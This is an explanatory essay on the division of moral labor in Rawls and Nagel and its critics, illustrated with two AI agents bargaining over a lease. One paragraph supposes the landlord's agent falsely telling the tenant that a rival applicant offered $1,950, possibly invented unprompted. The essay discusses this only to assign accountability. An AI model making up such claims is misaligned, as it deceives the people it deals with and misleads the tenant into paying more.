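# The division of moral labor between impartial institutions and partial agents

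## The problem and its basic terms

The division of moral labor is a proposal in political philosophy about who has to be fair to everyone. Its best-known proponents, the American philosophers John Rawls and Thomas Nagel, wanted to accommodate two convictions that most people hold despite the tension between them. One is that a person may, and often should, care specially for some people, such as her children, friends, or paying clients. The other is that everyone matters equally.

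Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, gave the classic statement of the second conviction when he held that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good counts for more than anyone else's. Few people live that way. A parent who saw her child as one among millions would seem monstrous to most observers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), while a judge or an umpire who favored her child would be failing at her job. Nagel accepts Sidgwick's claim that everyone is equally important, but asks whether it should dominate decisions about what to do, given that each person also has her own life to lead.

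In this debate, partiality means giving more weight to some people's interests than to others'. People are usually partial in some respects and impartial in others. The philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality as holding only in a certain respect and toward a certain group. One encyclopedia gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. Without contradiction, she treats her children alike, treats the candidates alike, and puts her own children ahead of other people's. Rules can also combine partiality and impartiality. The philosopher Brad Hooker points out that a rule requiring parents to look after their own children demands partial conduct, yet people can defend the rule on impartial grounds and apply it impartially. The division of moral labor similarly combines the two, with institutions acting impartially and individuals acting partially.

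### A lease between two agents

Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent, a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, to get her a one-bedroom apartment as cheaply as possible. The firm that owns the building has its own agent, instructed to get the highest rent it can from someone who will pay on time. The listed rent is $2,000 a month. The firm would accept as little as $1,800 rather than leave the apartment empty, and the tenant would pay up to $1,950 rather than lose it. Any rent between those figures is better for both of them than no deal, and the agents bargain over where in that range it falls, as well as over the deposit, the length of the lease and who pays for repairs.

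The tenant's agent negotiates the rent by bringing up vacancies down the street, and the landlord's agent responds by bringing up other applicants. Each favors its own side, as its instructions require. Neither is looking for the fair rent or making allowance for the family that would have had the apartment if this tenant had not come along. For the overall result to be fair, the fairness has to come from housing law that caps deposits and forbids discrimination, courts that hear disputes, and taxes that pay for help to people who could not afford the apartment at any rent the agents might agree on.

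The figures are invented, but the agents resemble products already in use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that renters were using AI chatbots to find apartments, and that RentCafe, a national search site, had brought its AI assistant to 15 cities. For landlords, Multi-Housing News' *The 24/7 Leasing Agent* describes agents that answer renters' questions and book tours at two in the morning. In the running case, the agents also bargain. The quality of the agent may matter a good deal there, since AI agents differ widely in negotiating skill, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025).

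### The proposal and what it needs

The division of moral labor is a proposal that institutions such as law, courts and taxation should meet the demands of impartial justice by securing a fair overall distribution of rights, opportunities and resources. Individuals may then pursue their own aims and favor the people they care about, as long as they follow the rules.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* summarizes Rawls's version: constitutions and laws provide background fairness, and people are free to live as they see fit within those fair rules. In *Equality and Partiality*, Nagel reaches a similar view from the idea that each person has both a personal and an impersonal standpoint. G. A. Cohen, the proposal's most prominent critic, argues that justice also applies to how people act within the rules.

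Partial agents include a father saving for his daughter's education and a lawyer working for a client, so "partial" here does not mean "selfish". In his symposium with Munoz-Dardé on the division of moral labor, Samuel Scheffler presents it as a strategy for accommodating diverse values and adds that it is "not an apology for economic self-interest".

Agents' permission to be partial within the rules depends on institutions securing justice. If institutions fail to do so, "I kept within the rules" is a much weaker defense. The division therefore depends on three conditions.

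1. The rules are good enough to yield justice when people act partially within them.
2. People obey the rules.
3. Someone keeps the rules in repair.

The first condition is that the overall distribution of housing and income must be just even when thousands of tenants and landlords push for as much as the rules allow. Not every lease has to be at the ideal rent. The rules also may not rely on people holding back out of habit or good nature, because people are not required to show such restraint under the division of moral labor.

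Rawls began with what he called ideal theory, which assumes that citizens are generally willing to comply with the principles they have chosen, and he left law-breaking for later. A tenant cannot assume that her landlord will comply, and a cap on deposits does little for her if the landlord ignores it and she cannot spare the time or money to go to court.

Rental housing offers a recent example of how institutions get repaired. Many landlords had begun to use software that recommends rents, and the practice drew antitrust suits. In October 2025 the governors of California and New York signed laws to crack down on it, Fortune (2025) reported, and a growing number of cities, including Philadelphia and Seattle, passed ordinances. People had to notice the practice, object to it, draft the bills and vote. In a review of Nagel's book for the *Michigan Law Review*, Daniel A. Cohen (1993), not the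 critic G. A. Cohen, observes that institutions depend on the support of the same individuals whose lives they shape.

One condition can fail while the others hold. For example, a city might have an excellent deposit law that landlords break, while another might have conscientious landlords but a housing code last revised before rent-setting software existed.

### Rawls's two principles of justice

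The first condition refers to rules that "yield justice", which requires a standard of justice. The most influential standard in this debate is the one Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and revised over the next thirty years. It applies to a society's major institutions taken as one system, which he called the basic structure. Gabriel (2022) explains in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that people have relative freedom to pursue their own objectives outside the basic structure. Rawls's principles therefore apply to the tax code and the housing code, but not directly to the rent an individual landlord asks.

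The first principle, in the final version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* reproduces, gives everyone an equal claim to a full set of basic liberties that all citizens can enjoy at once. Nothing can cancel that claim. The liberties include freedom of conscience, speech and association, the right to vote and hold office, and treatment under the rule of law. For the political liberties, Rawls requires more than formal equality. Citizens with similar talent and motivation should have similar chances to win office or influence an election, whatever their social class.

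The second principle allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. The first is that the better positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have the same prospects, whether they were born rich or poor. If talent and willingness are spread evenly across classes, about a quarter of the people in any occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families. The second condition, the difference principle, requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

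The first principle takes priority over the second, and fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. For example, a government may not exempt college students from a military draft on the ground that educated civilians will raise economic growth, because that would trade a basic liberty for economic gain.

The table illustrates the difference principle using three of the four imaginary economies in the encyclopedia's entry on Rawls, with names added. Each figure is the average income over a lifetime of a representative member of the group.

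| Economy | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Moderate | 30,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 |
| Steep | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

The difference principle favors the economy with the highest figure in the worst-off group's column, which is the moderate economy, at 30,000. The equal economy loses despite having no inequality, because a move to the moderate economy would triple the income of the people at the bottom. The steep economy is by far the richest, with an average income of about 207,000 against 90,000 in the moderate one if the three groups are the same size. A move from moderate to steep would give the best-off group another 350,000 and the middle group another 10,000, but the principle rules it out, however large the gain at the top, because the worst-off group would lose 10,000.

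A legislature applying the difference principle to rent rules or property taxes would ask how each option affects the people with the least over whole lifetimes, not whether one tenant got a good deal from one landlord. The worst-off group differs from the weaker side in a bargain, since some tenants are surgeons and some landlords are retired couples with a single apartment to let.

### Agents, principals and third parties

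Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an AI agent takes actions such as buying, filing, booking or negotiating. A current example is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on November 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's release notes (2026), the agent finds a sweater or a hotel room, the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, and the agent pays once she approves the purchase.

The principal is the person or organization for whom an agent acts. In the lease case, the tenant is the principal of one agent and the firm is the principal of the other. AI developers use the word a little differently. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model,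 and the users who talk to it. If a renter with no agent of her own types questions into a landlord's leasing assistant, and the assistant runs on Claude, she is a user and so a principal in Anthropic's sense, even though the assistant's purpose is to fill the landlord's building. This report uses "principal" in its ordinary sense, so the principal in this example is the landlord.

A third party is anyone whom an agent's actions affect and who is not its principal. For the landlord's agent, that includes the tenant, even though she is a party to the lease. It also includes the applicant who loses the apartment and the neighbors whose next rent the landlord will base partly on this one. Anthropic's document describes nearly the same situation, in which Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. Anthropic asks Claude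 to be honest and considerate toward the other side "but without representing their interests in the negotiation".

### Four kinds of rule

Several sets of rules bear on the two agents at once, and they differ in who writes them and whose conduct they govern.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whose conduct it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, courts and public agencies | Everyone in the jurisdiction | California's 2025 law against rent-setting software |
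| Model specification | The developer of an AI model | The model | An agent should stay within the scope its user has agreed to |
| Usage policy | The developer of an AI model | The people and firms that use the model | Customers may not use the model to defraud rental applicants |
| Platform's terms | The company that runs a website or service | Everyone who uses the site, in person or through an agent | Automated accounts may not submit rental applications |

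The last two examples are hypothetical. The one for model specifications comes from OpenAI, whose Model Spec is a "public description of how we want our models to behave" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In September 2025 the company added principles for agents (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). An agent should act like a consultant with an agreed scope of work, keeping to the actions and costs that the user has accepted, and should prefer reversible steps. Such a specification describes a target, and OpenAI does not claim that its models already meet it perfectly (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

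The same company writes both the model specification, which covers the model's behavior, and the usage policy, which covers the customer's, so the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic requires operators to accept its usage policies and take responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. Platform terms come from a different company, which may have no dealings with the developer. A shop's website may reject a purchase even though the user has approved it. OpenAI cautions in the notes on Wallet that some sites may not support purchases by agents.

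Suppose the landlord's agent falsely tells the tenant that another applicant has offered $1,950. If the landlord told the agent to bluff, the landlord may have broken the developer's usage policy. If the agent runs on Claude and made up the applicant unprompted, it departed from Anthropic's specification. The rental site may prohibit false statements and may close the landlord's account. In either case, the landlord can face legal penalties. Forney's Findings' *Despite unclear accountability rules, housing providers implement AI leasing agents* cites an email from Joel Cohn, legislative director of the Office of the Tenant Advocate in Washington, DC, who says that authorities can generally penalize a landlord for misinforming tenants and that "Having been AI-generated is no defense."

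## Nagel's two standpoints and his institutional solution

Housing law, usage policies and platform terms all constrain the two leasing agents from outside. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Thomas Nagel argued that a defense of such rules had to start with a conflict within each person, which he saw as the source of the hardest problems in political philosophy. Nagel (2016) recalls in the German edition, *Eine Abhandlung über Gleichheit und Parteilichkeit*, that most of the book began as the John Locke Lectures, which he gave at Oxford in 1990 while meeting weekly with a group that included G. A. Cohen and Samuel Scheffler. He warns in the first chapter that he will not solve the problem. He thinks nobody yet has an acceptable political ideal, and he mainly wants to explain why one is so hard to find. He does propose the general form of an answer, which is the division of moral labor.

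### Two standpoints in one person

Most of what a person sees and wants belongs to her personal standpoint, the view from where she is. In his 1987 essay *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel includes among this standpoint's motives a person's interests and her attachments and commitments to people, projects and particular things. For example, the tenant in the lease case may want the apartment because it is near her mother.

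She can also think about the world without considering which person in it she is. She still takes into account everything that she, the landlord and the disappointed family want, but ignores which of those wants are her own. Nagel calls this the impersonal standpoint and compares it with physics, where scientists go further and leave out even the fact that they are human. Without the impersonal standpoint, he thinks, there would be no ethics, only conflicts and compromises between private points of view, which would sometimes happen to agree.

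From the impersonal standpoint, a person recognizes that what happens to each individual matters equally. Nagel had already called this "the basic moral insight" in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), a passage that *Morality—and the State* (2022) quotes and disputes. The person also recognizes that each life has a special importance to whoever is living it, and much of the argument depends on this second recognition. The tenant can see, without considering who she is, that every other applicant has a mother and plans too. Impartial concern for these people therefore has to leave them room to care about their own lives, so there is some impartial support for partiality.

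Nagel compares people's claims in pairs, according to Daniel Cohen's critique in the *Michigan Law Review*, rather than adding up gains and losses across people as a utilitarian would. But he is less strict than Rawls. Colin Macleod's critical notice *Partial Equality* (1998) cites a passage in which Nagel lets large enough benefits to enough better-off people outweigh the claims of the worse-off. Rawls's difference principle forbids moving from the moderate economy to the steep one however much the top group gains, while Nagel would leave the matter open to argument.

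### What nobody could reasonably reject

A state forces its rules on people, most of whom never chose to live under it. Nagel infers that, ideally, every citizen should be able to authorize the way the state uses its power. He applies this standard to principles, institutions and procedures, so a citizen may strongly oppose a particular budget and still have no complaint against the system that produced it.

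The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had proposed judging acts by rules that no one could reasonably reject. Nagel extends the idea to political systems, relying on imagined citizens rather than an actual vote. These citizens have ordinary attachments but want terms that other people with attachments of their own could accept. A citizen can reasonably reject a system if it gives her interests too little weight or if it asks too much of her for the sake of others.

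An invented society has four cleaners for every surgeon. The surgeon earns $300,000 a year before tax and each cleaner earns $20,000. The state taxes the surgeon and splits the money equally among the four cleaners. We assume, unrealistically, that everyone works just as hard at every tax rate.

| Tax on the surgeon | Surgeon's final income | Each cleaner's final income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $270,000 | $27,500 |
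| 40% | $180,000 | $50,000 |
| About 75% | $76,000 | $76,000 |

At 10 percent, a cleaner can object that his interests count for too little. A move to 40 percent would cost the surgeon $90,000 and bring him only $22,500. But she might give up a second home, while he might no longer have to choose between paying the rent and seeing a dentist, so his objection to the lower rate is plausibly stronger than hers to the higher one.

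At 75 percent, incomes become equal, but the surgeon objects. She is handing over three quarters of her pay and, with it, much of what she had planned to do for her own children, and she can say that this is too much to ask of anyone. Someone who considered only that everyone matters equally might see nothing wrong with it.

Whether a 40 percent rate is legitimate depends on which rates the surgeon and the cleaner can each reasonably refuse. Suppose the surgeon cannot reasonably refuse any rate up to 45 percent, and the cleaner cannot reasonably refuse any rate of 40 percent or more. Then every rate from 40 to 45 percent is legitimate. Now suppose the surgeon can reasonably refuse anything above 35 percent and the cleaner anything below 50. Then no rate is legitimate, because at least one of them can reasonably refuse every rate, and both can refuse 40 percent. Nagel fears that large inequalities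 put rich and poor in this second position. *Partial Equality* quotes a passage in which he says that the poor may grant that the rich are not unreasonable to resist further sacrifice, and still reasonably refuse to accept what they get as enough.

The lease also had a range of possible agreements, from $1,800 to $1,950, but bargaining strength helped set that range, since a landlord with ten applicants can hold out for more. Bargaining strength plays no part in Nagel's test, so the surgeon does not lower her limit by threatening to emigrate. If a system passes the test, Nagel thinks citizens have a reason to help maintain it apart from the threat of punishment.

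If some rate passes, the state can collect the tax and leave the surgeon to spend the rest on the people and projects she cares about. She does not have to ask at every purchase whether a cleaner's child needs the money more. Institutions meet the impartial demand by allocating resources and leave room for what Nagel calls "private differentiation". According to *Nagel, Thomas* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), this attempt to ease the conflict was influenced by G. A. Cohen's complaint that Rawls attended to institutions and neglected personal choice.

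### Negative responsibility

The surgeon might say the comparison is unfair because a 40 percent tax takes $120,000 of her money, whereas a state that taxed nothing would only let people keep what they earn. She might argue that taking people's money surely needs more justification than letting them keep it.

Nagel denies this with what he calls the doctrine of negative responsibility. A society is responsible for the distribution of income, wealth, social position, health and education whenever a different feasible policy would have changed it. A tax rate of zero is a policy that needs defending like any other. As Nagel writes in a passage Daniel Cohen quotes, "Every arrangement has to be justified by comparison with every other real possibility." Nagel rejects Robert Nozick's libertarianism, in which strong property rights block redistribution, on similar grounds. He judges such a regime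 by how it affects the lives of the people under it, and he thinks it fails.

People often take the opposite view. In Daniel Cohen's example, people may feel that society is responsible if the police lock up someone innocent, but they blame only the criminal if the police leave a dangerous man at large and he commits a serious crime. American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim against a social service agency that had negligently failed to protect a boy from his father. The Court reasoned that the due process clause forbids states to deprive people of life or liberty but does not oblige them to provide services.

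Nagel would keep the distinction in some cases. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he thinks the state may not kill an innocent person even to prevent a larger number of murders, because its responsibility not to violate rights is stronger than its responsibility to stop citizens from violating them. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* defends the same asymmetry with the case of a police officer who can reach five drowning people only by driving over a man with a broken leg. It also denies that a state authorizes whatever it fails to prevent. Extending that point to poverty looks like a weak objection to Nagel, because although employers and landlords set most wages and rents, these depend on property and contract law that the state enforces.

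The doctrine also explains how moral labor is divided. When a landlord turns a family away, responsibility for where they sleep that night falls on a city that could have housed them, not on the landlord, even if no city official ever dealt with them. Nagel later confined these demands to people subject to the same political institutions, a view that *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (2016) examines.

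### Whether citizens would support such a system

Nagel stresses that the people who staff these institutions and vote for them never stop having a personal standpoint. The surgeon would have to spend the week trying to earn more and then vote for a tax that takes 40 percent of it.

Nagel doubts that the society he knows produces such voters. Democratic politics encourages people to treat public institutions as a means to private ends. Capitalism, which he generally prefers to the alternatives, creates large inequalities that parents pass on to their children. *Partial Equality* raises a deeper difficulty that would remain even if everyone began as a sincere egalitarian. Impartial concern seems to permit people to be acquisitive, and acquisitiveness then weakens their commitment to the equality that impartial concern requires. If that is right, the permission central to the division of moral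 labor erodes the support that the division needs.

A theory that ignored this would be utopian in the bad sense, which for Nagel means that most people could not live by it or learn to through any feasible process. Wrongly believing that they could may do harm, because someone may try to impose such a life by force. He cites Hannah Arendt's remark that one can break a great many eggs without making an omelet. He was writing as communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, and he insisted that its defeat had not disposed of the ideal of equality. He also did not accept people's present motives as a permanent limit. He hoped that people would come to believe in negative responsibility, so that the surgeon would see her income as partly the result of policy, but he offered little more than speculation about how this would happen.

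David Estlund thinks that philosophers often exaggerate the conflict between equality and a morality that permits partiality. *I Will If You Will* argues that people may no longer favor themselves when enough good is at stake, and that others can increase the amount of good at stake. Suppose a doctor may decline to work four extra hours a week. Nine colleagues then promise four hours each on condition that she joins them. Her agreement would produce forty hours of care, though she still works only four of them, and she may no longer be free to refuse. Nobody is paid more, so the arrangement adds no income inequality. Estlund shows that people may be less morally free to refuse than Nagel supposed. But Nagel also worried about what people will actually do, and the arrangement depends on the colleagues being willing to make the offer.

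### The guaranteed minimum

Under a less demanding proposal, impartiality requires only that everyone be guaranteed rights and liberties, security, self-respect and basic material needs. No one has a claim on what others have above that level. The surgeon would probably find this easier to accept than a 40 percent tax.

Nagel thinks the proposal fails in principle because the people at the floor could still reasonably reject it. Suppose the state declares $27,500 to be the guaranteed minimum. The cleaner's objection to the 10 percent tax would be as strong as before, because the surgeon would still have almost ten times his income and a further transfer would still do more for him than for her.

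Others think that what matters is whether people have a decent minimum. In *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that the fundamental problem is too many people being poor, and observes that a society could eliminate income inequality by making everyone equally poor. Nathanson starts from Nagel's outrage at deprivation but defends a decent minimum, with room for justified inequality above it. Frankfurt's example does little to undermine Nagel's view, because Nagel doesn't object to unequal incomes as such, and everyone in a uniformly poor society could reasonably reject that arrangement if something better were feasible. Nagel and these critics disagree about people like the cleaner on $50,000. Nagel thinks the cleaner may still have a complaint if someone else has more than three times as much, even if he lives decently.

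Nagel nevertheless accepts a high minimum as a practical aim, with healthy, comfortable and decent conditions of life for everyone, and fair equality of opportunity. He calls this "hardly an unworthy goal" and suspects that nobody can seriously pursue more until people take that much for granted. The concession fits his doubts about motivation, since people might vote for a high minimum without becoming much more impartial.

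G. A. Cohen, reviewing the book for the *London Review of Books* in *Mind the gap*, expects critics to Nagel's right to ask why he is so sure that a high minimum with large inequalities above it is not enough. He expects them also to ask how very heavy taxes on inheritance and gifts can respect a person's desire to benefit her family. Nagel can reply that inheritance is one of the main ways in which acceptable partiality in one generation leads to unacceptable inequality in the next. A parent can still help her children in many other ways, though how much of her help the state may tax is again a question about what is reasonable.

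### Objections to the book

The legitimacy test depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Daniel Cohen doubts whether the test has any content, since in Anglo-American law a "reasonable" belief is generally whatever twelve jurors say it is on a given day. The tax example supports his doubt to some extent, because the limits of 35, 45 and 50 percent were stipulated, not derived from the test. Nagel relies on intuition and argues that people can often tell that something is wrong before they can say what would be right. That may be enough to reject the 10 percent and 75 percent schemes, but it will not settle a disagreement between 38 and 42 percent.

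Daniel Cohen also faults Nagel for ignoring communitarian critics, who hold that a society must decide what sort of people its members should be before it designs institutions for them. This seems unfair, since motives are a central concern of Nagel's book. Cohen's complaint about "internal goods" such as self-discipline and self-esteem is harder to answer. These goods affect what people can do with their lives, and they depend on relations of class, race and gender as well as on money. A transfer of $22,500 is a crude way to provide the self-respect that Nagel includes in his high minimum.

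Politics differs from private morality because it involves many agents, and Dumouchel (1996), in *Thomas Nagel, Égalité et partialité*, charges Nagel with turning their conflicts into a conflict inside one person. Nagel links the impersonal standpoint to the claims of the collectivity, but actual collectivities are often far from impartial. A town council that bans apartment buildings to protect house prices acts for the community but favors its homeowners. The legitimacy test can survive this objection, since the people shut out by the ban can say that their interests counted for too little. The objection seems much more damaging to Nagel's identification of the impersonal standpoint with the collective one. Still, Nagel does not entirely overlook the variety of agents. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, part of which he reworked for the chapter on toleration in *Equality and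 Partiality*, he recognizes that political opponents also disagree about what impartiality requires. He looks for a higher-order impartiality to govern such disputes, but concedes that the motive for it is obscure.

Dumouchel also finds Nagel unclear about whose unanimity counts. It could be the agreement of all rational beings, or what the members of an actual society would accept if they reasoned well. The second reading fits the book better, because Nagel wants terms for people with the attachments they really have. Dumouchel also complains that Nagel derives egalitarianism from impartiality as if the step were obvious. Comparing people in pairs supplies part of the missing argument, since a given sum usually matters more to the person who has less. But Nagel also lets large enough gains to enough better-off people outweigh the claims of people with less, and he gives no formula for deciding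 when they do.

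## Rawls's division between rules for institutions and rules for individuals

Nagel began with a conflict inside each person, while Rawls came to institutions by asking what a theory of justice should judge first. His answer was the basic structure. In a note to *The Basic Structure as Subject* (Rawls, 1978), he admits that *A Theory of Justice* had not sufficiently explained this choice. He published a first version of the essay in 1977, added two sections for the 1978 version, and later included it in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Much of the argument about his division of labor goes back to a few paragraphs of this essay.

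### What the basic structure contains

Rawls's basic structure includes the political constitution, the legally recognized forms of property, the organization of the economy and the nature of the family. Together, these institutions assign fundamental rights and duties and shape how the advantages of cooperation are divided.

In the lease case, the basic structure includes the property law that lets a firm own the building and the tax system that takes a share of the rent, but not the firm itself. Rawls thinks associations such as firms, churches and universities need principles of their own, although the law limits what they may do to their members. He works out principles for one subject at a time, and those for the basic structure constrain the rest, whereas utilitarians apply one principle to everything from tax codes to private promises.

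Rawls deliberately leaves the boundary between the two kinds of rules vague. Zanitelli (2019), in *Rawls and private law*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls says that he starts with a loose characterization and will make it more exact as particular questions come up. Some disputes about his view are about where he should have put the boundary.

### Why it comes first

Rawls's best-known reason is that the effects of the basic structure are deep and start at birth. Nobody chooses the society she is born into, and most people never leave it. He lists three kinds of luck that affect a person's prospects: the class she starts in, her native talents and her chances to develop them, and her good or bad fortune later on, such as an illness or a regional slump. Institutions largely determine how much each of these matters. A child's serious illness, for example, does much more damage to a family's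 prospects where the family has to pay for treatment.

Institutions also shape what people want. People fit their ambitions to what they can realistically expect, so if a society offers cleaners' children few routes into medicine, fewer of them will probably want to be surgeons. This makes it hard to judge institutions by how well they satisfy wants they helped to produce.

Rawls adds that even fair agreements can together erode the conditions that made them fair, so someone has to maintain those conditions. He later granted that none of these reasons was decisive. They show that institutions matter enormously, but not that justice applies only to institutions. G. A. Cohen would base an objection on this gap, since customs and personal choices also deeply affect people's lives.

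### Two kinds of rule

Rawls separates the rules that regulate the whole system over time, such as those on inheritance, taxation and public education, from the rules that people follow in particular transactions, such as those on contracts, fraud and duress. He also recognizes moral principles for individuals, including a natural duty to support just institutions.

Rawls thinks rules for transactions have to be simple. In the passages Zanitelli quotes, he describes them as "practical and public directives" and contrasts them with mathematical functions, which can be as complicated as anyone likes. People cannot work out the combined effect of their own and everyone else's actions, or foresee how circumstances will change, so a sensible rule does not require them to.

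Suppose the law told landlords to charge whatever rent would do most for the worst-off over their whole lives. A landlord would have to know whether a tenant is poorer than the family turned away, where that family will go next, what other landlords will charge and whether lower rents will discourage building. Even a landlord who wanted to obey could not tell whether they had, and neither could a court. But to obey a law that caps the deposit at one month's rent, a landlord only has to compare the deposit with the rent.

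Part of this argument rests on human limits that an AI agent may not share. The firm's agent could apply a formula that no landlord would work out by hand, so rules for transactions could perhaps be more complicated than Rawls thought sensible. But faster calculation would not tell the agent where the disappointed family will be living in ten years, and the tenant and the court would still need a way to check that the agent had followed the rule.

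Rawls says that once the two kinds of rule are in place, individuals and associations are free to pursue their own ends, knowing that elsewhere in the system "the corrections necessary to preserve background justice are being made". This is his clearest statement of the division of moral labor, and its wording makes that freedom conditional on those corrections.

### Pure procedural justice

If the corrections are being made, Rawls can say without inspecting the outcome of people's bargains that it is just. He calls this pure procedural justice and illustrates it with gambling. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever they hold at the end is fair, though no one could have picked out those holdings as the fair ones beforehand. A criminal trial is different because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, so even a well-run trial can reach the wrong verdict.

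Rawls treats income and wealth in a just society like gamblers' winnings from fair bets. If the basic structure is just and everyone follows its rules, the resulting distribution is just, whatever it is. In such a society, a tenant whose agent settles on a rent of $1,940 suffers no injustice merely because her neighbor's agent got an identical apartment for $1,820.

Rawls, like Robert Nozick, judges holdings by how people came by them. But Nozick has rules only for acquiring and transferring property, and no special principle for the system as a whole. Rawls also requires institutions that keep wealth from becoming so concentrated that the rich dominate politics or that a child's prospects depend mainly on her parents' money. Zanitelli warns that the name "pure procedural justice" makes the theory seem less concerned with results than it is. The difference principle is also about results,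 but it compares whole sets of institutions, not the holdings of particular people.

Rawls compares such institutions to the draft in professional basketball, which gives the weakest teams the first pick of new players. The draft keeps teams evenly matched enough that next season's games are worth playing. It does not change the score of any game or require players to go easy on weaker opponents.

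### The branches of government

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) divides the work of keeping the system fair among four branches of government. These branches are functions rather than departments, so a single ministry might serve several. He then adds a fifth branch for spending that justice does not require. The housing examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from Rawls.

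| Branch | Task | Example from rental housing |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Keep markets competitive and correct prices that leave out social costs | Stop landlords from using shared software to fix rents |
| Stabilization | Keep employment reasonably full | Limit the layoffs that leave tenants unable to pay |
| Transfer | Guarantee a social minimum | Supplement the income of a family that cannot afford any rent on offer |
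| Distribution | Prevent concentrations of wealth and raise the revenue that justice requires | Tax the inheritance of a large holding of apartment buildings |
| Exchange | Provide public goods beyond what justice requires | Build a park that residents agree to pay for |

A competitive market distributes income without regard to need. Rawls therefore assigns the task of meeting needs to the transfer branch, which he expects to do this more effectively than minimum wages would. Once everyone has a suitable minimum, he thinks it may be perfectly fair for a reasonably competitive market to determine the rest of people's incomes.

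The exchange branch gives partiality a place inside government too. Its representatives properly vote their own interests, whereas ideal legislators designing the other branches do not. A proposal passes only if nearly everyone agrees on how to pay for it. Rawls reasons that if the distribution of income is already just, the state is no more justified in making some people pay for a park that others want than in making them pay for the others' furniture.

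Inheritance tax is the clearest example of a task that no rule for individuals could perform. Rawls intends it to correct the distribution of wealth gradually and continually, not to raise money. He suggests applying progressive rates to what each heir receives instead of to the whole estate. Suppose each heir pays nothing on the first $1 million and 50 percent on anything above it. If a landlord leaves $10 million to one daughter, she pays $4.5 million in tax and keeps $5.5 million. If the landlord leaves $1 million to each of ten people, nobody pays anything. Parents can still favor their children under this tax, but less tax is due if they spread their wealth among more people.

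A moral rule that parents should leave no more than equal opportunity allows would work badly. Whether a bequest of $5 million threatens anyone's opportunities depends on how many other families leave as much, and on how far money buys good schools and political influence. A mother who gave her estate away would barely change either, and her own child would lose the inheritance. Rawls does not know where the limit lies either, and leaves it to "political judgment guided by theory, good sense, and plain hunch". But a legislature can bind everyone at once, and can change the tax rate if its first guess is wrong.

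Rawls was less definite about other taxes. *Incentives and taxation in Rawls's institutional theory of justice* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2026) finds his proposals surprisingly poorly articulated and concludes that the two principles do not dictate a single tax scheme. For ordinary revenue, Rawls leaned toward a flat-rate tax on what people spend. But he proposed this for an ideal society, and he allowed that steeply progressive income taxes might be justified in existing ones.

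In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls wishes he had distinguished more sharply between a welfare state and what he calls a property-owning democracy. A welfare state redistributes income at the end of each period to people who have lost out. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and skills widely at the start. The "corrections" therefore do more than adjust market outcomes afterward. In the society Rawls preferred, the tenant would have savings and an education when she negotiated, so she could more easily turn down a bad offer.

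### The dispute over contract and property law

Rawls names the forms of property as part of the basic structure. Contract law is harder to place, as is tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. The passage on the division of labor separates the basic structure from the rules for particular transactions, which suggests that contract law lies outside the structure. But as Zanitelli points out, Rawls seems to include it in the next paragraph, where he adds that "this structure" also enforces the rules on agreements.

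Whether contract law belongs to the basic structure affects how a legislature may judge rules on bargaining. Suppose it is considering a law requiring landlords to disclose how many genuine applicants they have. In either case, the legislature should ask whether disclosure makes the bargain fairer between landlord and tenant. If contract law is part of the basic structure, the legislature may also ask how disclosure would affect the people with the least over many thousands of leases.

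Kordana and Tabachnick (2005), in *Rawls and Contract Law*, call the first position the conventional view. It limits the basic structure to constitutional liberties and the system of taxes and transfers. Hevia, in *The Division of Responsibility and Contract Law*, gives an attractive account of contract that fits this view. In this account, society owes people an adequate share of opportunities and resources. Once they have it, they are responsible for how their lives go, and contract rules should set fair terms for their dealings with each other. A judge who decided a lease dispute by asking which side was poorer would not hold both sides to the same terms. Rules that favor tenants as a group can also fail to help the poorer side, since that is not always the tenant.

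Economists have a separate argument for leaving redistribution to taxes. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana (2022), in *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, trace it to Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argued in 1994 that an income tax redistributes more efficiently than legal rules do. Both methods weaken the incentive to earn, but a redistributive legal rule also distorts the conduct it governs. For example, a law that excused poor tenants from late fees would give landlords a reason to avoid renting to them. On this argument, legal rules should make society as rich as possible and leave redistribution to taxes and transfers.

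The same two legal scholars reply that this takes property rights as given, although the law creates them and they strongly affect who is rich. In *Taxation, the Private Law, and Distributive Justice*, they conclude more generally that anyone who thinks, as Rawls does, that institutions create property has no principled reason to confine distributive justice to taxes and transfers. *Contract Law as Fairness* (2015) also places contract law inside the basic structure. Rawls's account of the branches partly supports each side. He lets government redefine property rights, which goes well beyond taxing, yet he prefers transfers to minimum wages.

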